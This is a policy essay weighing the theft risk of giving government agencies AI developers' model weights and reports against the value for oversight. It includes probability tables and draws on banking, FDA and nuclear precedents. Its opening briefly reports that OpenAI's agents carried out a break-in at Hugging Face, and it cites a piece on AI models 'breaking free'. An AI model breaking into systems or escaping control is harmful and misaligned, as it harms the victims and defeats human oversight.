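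The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for oversight. The company disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, but the public did not learn until July 21 that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

These arguments show that officials need certain information, but usually not that they need to keep the files it comes from. An official who reads a transcript at the developer's office sees the danger as clearly as one who has a copy.

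### Companies that need help against spies

A third group thinks keeping the government out would itself be a security risk. Lohn told the congressional commission on China that many AI companies are "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. He wants specific, mandatory security standards. He suggests that if Congress won't pass a law, CISA might be able to order developers to report breaches, much as another agency already issues cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways. He also says Congress should demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it gives them public support.

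Covino and Delaney worry that Chinese hackers could learn more about American companies' internal models than American officials know. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used only internally were about two months ahead of those the public knew about. If China stole an internal model that US agencies had never seen, it would have better cyber tools than the people defending American networks.

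Much of the help this group wants would go from the government to the companies. Covino and Delaney ask intelligence agencies to warn developers about foreign hackers and to publish guidance on protecting internal models. Warning companies about hackers would give the government very few new company secrets. The America First Policy Institute wants officials to receive much more information, and one of its options is a monthly report to the NSA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department's testing centre and other offices. The report could list weaknesses in a company's models and infrastructure, so several agencies would each hold information that hackers could use to break in.

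### Leaving it to the classified agencies

If ordinary networks leak, the government could keep the most sensitive material on classified ones. Jason Ross Arnold comes close to this position. He would leave low-risk models alone but treat the riskiest ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Developers of the riskiest models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances. Arnold has also written a book on the failures of American open-government laws, so he does not favour secrecy by habit.

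Even agencies that handle classified information have not always kept secrets from China. In 1999 American intelligence agencies concluded that China had used espionage to obtain classified information about US nuclear weapons, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons programme.

The main objection is that secrecy also protects officials from scrutiny. For example, the framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409 is unpublished. Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" in August 2026, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). If agencies publish nothing about their tests, outsiders cannot tell whether an examination was careful, careless, or softened by officials to please a company.

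Secrecy could also help officials abuse their power. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, opposes vetting before release because an administration that can hold up a developer's revenue can demand concessions. It points out that China's register of algorithms began as a light requirement to report after release and grew into a licensing system. Officials could demand concessions more easily if outsiders couldn't see the rules.

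Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that wants the framework published, would rather put civilians in charge. The Miami Herald reported in May 2026 that the group wanted CAISI to lead on compulsory testing requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that in October the group also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. These proposals would make oversight easier for the public to follow, but they could send more secrets to a department with a poor security record. Congress could reduce that risk by having dangerous files kept on a classified system while the civilian office publishes the conclusions.

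### How much risk does the government add?

The calculations here use invented numbers and treat the risks as independent unless stated otherwise. In the earlier example, a developer had a 10% yearly chance of losing a secret, and sharing it with an agency that had a 5% chance raised the total risk from 10% to 14.5%.

If four agencies hold copies, the secret stays safe only when the developer and all four agencies protect it. The chance of that is 0.90 × 0.95⁴, or about 73.3%, so the chance of a theft is about 26.7%. That is more than two and a half times the 10% chance before any agency had a copy.

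| Who holds what | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Points added by government |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 10% | 0 |
| One agency has a copy | 14.5% | 4.5 |
| Four agencies have copies | 26.7% | 16.7 |
| Four agencies have copies and share a supplier | 19.7% | 9.7 |
| Four agencies and the developer share the supplier | 17.2% | 7.2 |
| One agency has a copy and attracts more attacks | 23.5% | 13.5 |
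| Four agencies can only question the model (theft of weights) | 10.7% | 0.7 |

**Shared suppliers.** Suppose all four agencies use the same email company, which has a 3% chance of a failure that exposes every copy. Each agency also has a 2.06% chance of failing by itself, so its overall risk is still 5%. The total risk falls from 26.7% to 19.7%, because the first calculation counted some thefts separately that are now a single theft. If the developer uses that email company too, and its 10% risk already includes the email company's failures, the total falls to 17.2%.

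If holding several companies' files tripled an agency's chance of a theft to 15%, the total chance of a theft with one agency would be 23.5%. Storing files together also makes it more likely that thieves will get all of them at once, even if they try no harder. If five companies' files were in five separate offices, each with an independent 5% annual chance of a theft, thieves would get all five in the same year about once in 3.2 million years. If the files were all in one office with the same 5% chance, and one break-in exposed everything, it would happen about once in 20 years.

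Officials with query-only access can question a model but don't hold its weights. If each agency's logins still added a 0.2% chance that a thief obtains the weights, four agencies would raise the overall risk of theft by only 0.7 percentage points. Restricting officials to queries would not make their notes and transcripts any safer.

The added risk also depends on how long an agency keeps its copy. If thieves were equally likely to strike on any day of the year, an agency that destroyed its copy after 30 days would add about 0.4 points instead of 4.5.

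If a developer had an 80% chance of losing its weights anyway, giving copies to four agencies would add only 3.7 percentage points to that risk. Someone who thinks developers' security is hopeless therefore can't consistently treat government copies as the main danger.

### The same points can mean very different losses

An extra 4.5 points of theft risk matters much more for model weights than for a summary report. If the theft of a model would do $10 billion of harm and the theft of a summary $2 million, the agency's copy of the model adds an expected loss of $450 million a year and its copy of the summary adds $90,000. A modest improvement in safety would justify giving the agency the summary but not the model.

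Now suppose that testing a model with the agency's own copy cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $1 billion, which leaves a net benefit of $550 million after subtracting the $450 million. If questioning the model on the developer's servers gave nine-tenths of the benefit, it would be worth $900 million and add only about $18 million in expected losses from theft. The agency should then choose the second method, since its net benefit would be about $882 million.

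So a supporter of government copies has to show that a copy would reveal enough extra information to justify the extra risk of theft, not just that oversight in general is worth the risk. A copy can meet that test if officials have good reason to think that a developer is tampering with the answers.

These figures leave out who bears the loss. A stolen training method mainly hurts its owner, but a stolen model could hurt people who had no say in the decision. The sum also counts several thefts as no worse than one. But a criminal gang that publishes a model could do new harm even if a foreign intelligence service already had it.

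### Do old breaches predict the loss of AI files?

Thefts of personnel records and email are good evidence of the risk to AI reports, because agencies often keep reports on similar systems. They are weaker evidence of the risk to model weights, because a well-run agency would have time to notice the weights being copied. At a steady 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 44 hours to copy a two-terabyte model but less than a tenth of a second to copy a one-megabyte report.

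But intruders were inside the Office of Personnel Management and the Comptroller's email for months. If those agencies had kept weights on the same networks, 44 hours would not have been much of an obstacle. Foreign spies may also want a leading model more than most of what they have stolen so far, so they could try harder than the old cases suggest.

In 2015, agencies responded to the theft of personnel records by requiring a second proof of identity at login much more widely. In 2023, hackers got around this by forging login tokens. Past breaches are therefore a better guide to whether hackers will get in again than to how they will do it, and we can infer little from them about isolated classified systems.

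### Does fear of leaks make companies share less?

Fear of leaks can quickly reduce sharing, as it did when several large banks stopped sending files electronically after the Comptroller's breach. So far, AI developers have not publicly done the same. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that by May 2026 every major American developer had agreed to let the government test unreleased models. Three of them agreed after the Treasury and Comptroller breaches became public.

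Companies also have other reasons to take part, such as winning federal contracts and staying on good terms with the White House. Outsiders can't see what they leave out. A company worried about leaks may keep attending meetings and filing reports but describe its problems more vaguely, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a centre for voluntary reporting of AI incidents, which would promise confidentiality to encourage companies to come forward. It cites reporting systems at the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as models. In aviation, keeping the reports away from the regulator helped. The FAA set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report dangerous mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over receiving the reports the next year.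 NASA removes names before passing on what it learns.

But pilots mainly feared punishment. An AI developer may also fear spies and competitors, so a legal promise of secrecy may not reassure it. In 2002 Congress exempted information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure from public records requests. Four years later the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security still had to persuade companies that it would protect the information and that sharing it was worthwhile.

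### Is the concern sincere?

The 2024 comments suggest that many companies were concerned about leaks, but more concerned about paperwork. SIIA and CCIA both began with the burden of reporting every quarter and asked to report once or twice a year instead. The bureau had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Both groups thought this was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same complaint and mentioned security only in its final request.

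Some opponents made their case without relying on the risk of leaks. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) says that "knowledge is power" and that the data would help the government, but objects to selecting models by the computing power used to train them. In R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer says that disclosure rules can backfire by producing information that isn't very useful. These critics' use of other arguments suggests that leaks are not simply the industry's favourite excuse.

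Companies could certainly use that excuse, though. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal would let a company write its own safety report and remove passages to protect "security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Khan thinks those categories are broad enough to cover almost anything, and suggests filing a complete version confidentially with a regulator, who could check what the company removed. This would make it harder to hide embarrassing facts, but the regulator would then hold the sort of file that thieves want.

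A company may warn about leaks because it wants less regulation and still be right that an agency's email is insecure. Officials have interests too. The NSA, for example, wants to use the best models as well as test them.

A regulator can better judge whether a developer is withholding information mainly for fear of leaks by offering a safer way to share it. If the developer refuses to email its security plans but lets examiners read them at its offices, the concern was real and the visit addresses it. If it also refuses the visit, fear of leaks is probably not its main reason, unless it can explain what examiners might still leak after reading the plans there.

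### What banking, drug and nuclear oversight tolerate

Other regulators have kept the power to demand companies' secrets after failing to protect them. In 2016 a House committee reported that hackers, probably working for the Chinese government, had repeatedly broken into computers, including the chairman's, at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises banks. Two years later a jury convicted a former employee of taking confidential plans for how large banks would be wound up if they failed. Congress still requires large banks to submit these plans, because a disorderly collapse could harm the public far more than a leak.

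The FDA receives detailed accounts of how companies make their drugs. In 2012 a court sentenced one of its chemists, Cheng Yi Liang, to five years in prison for using confidential information about drug approvals to make more than $3 million on the stock market. After his conviction, the government still required companies to show the agency their evidence before selling drugs.

A stolen drug file is less useful than a stolen AI model, though. The thief still needs a factory, and patents and the approval process make it hard to sell a copy openly in the United States. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, and doesn't need anyone's permission. Drug regulation is therefore a good precedent for giving regulators test results and manufacturing details, but a poor one for giving them the complete product in a form that anyone can copy.

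Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a leak could help someone attack the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews power plants' security plans and stages mock attacks to test them. Even when the details are unclassified, it protects them under a special category of sensitive information. Still, the press reported in 2014 that hackers had broken into the NRC's own computers three times in about three years, according to its inspector general.

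The commission can inspect reactors without taking possession of them. It also partly answers the complaint that secrecy prevents accountability by sending Congress two versions of its annual report on security inspections, one with the sensitive details and one that the public can read. An AI regulator could do the same, publishing how many models it tested, how many failed and whether it had lost any files, while giving the dangerous details only to the committees that oversee it.
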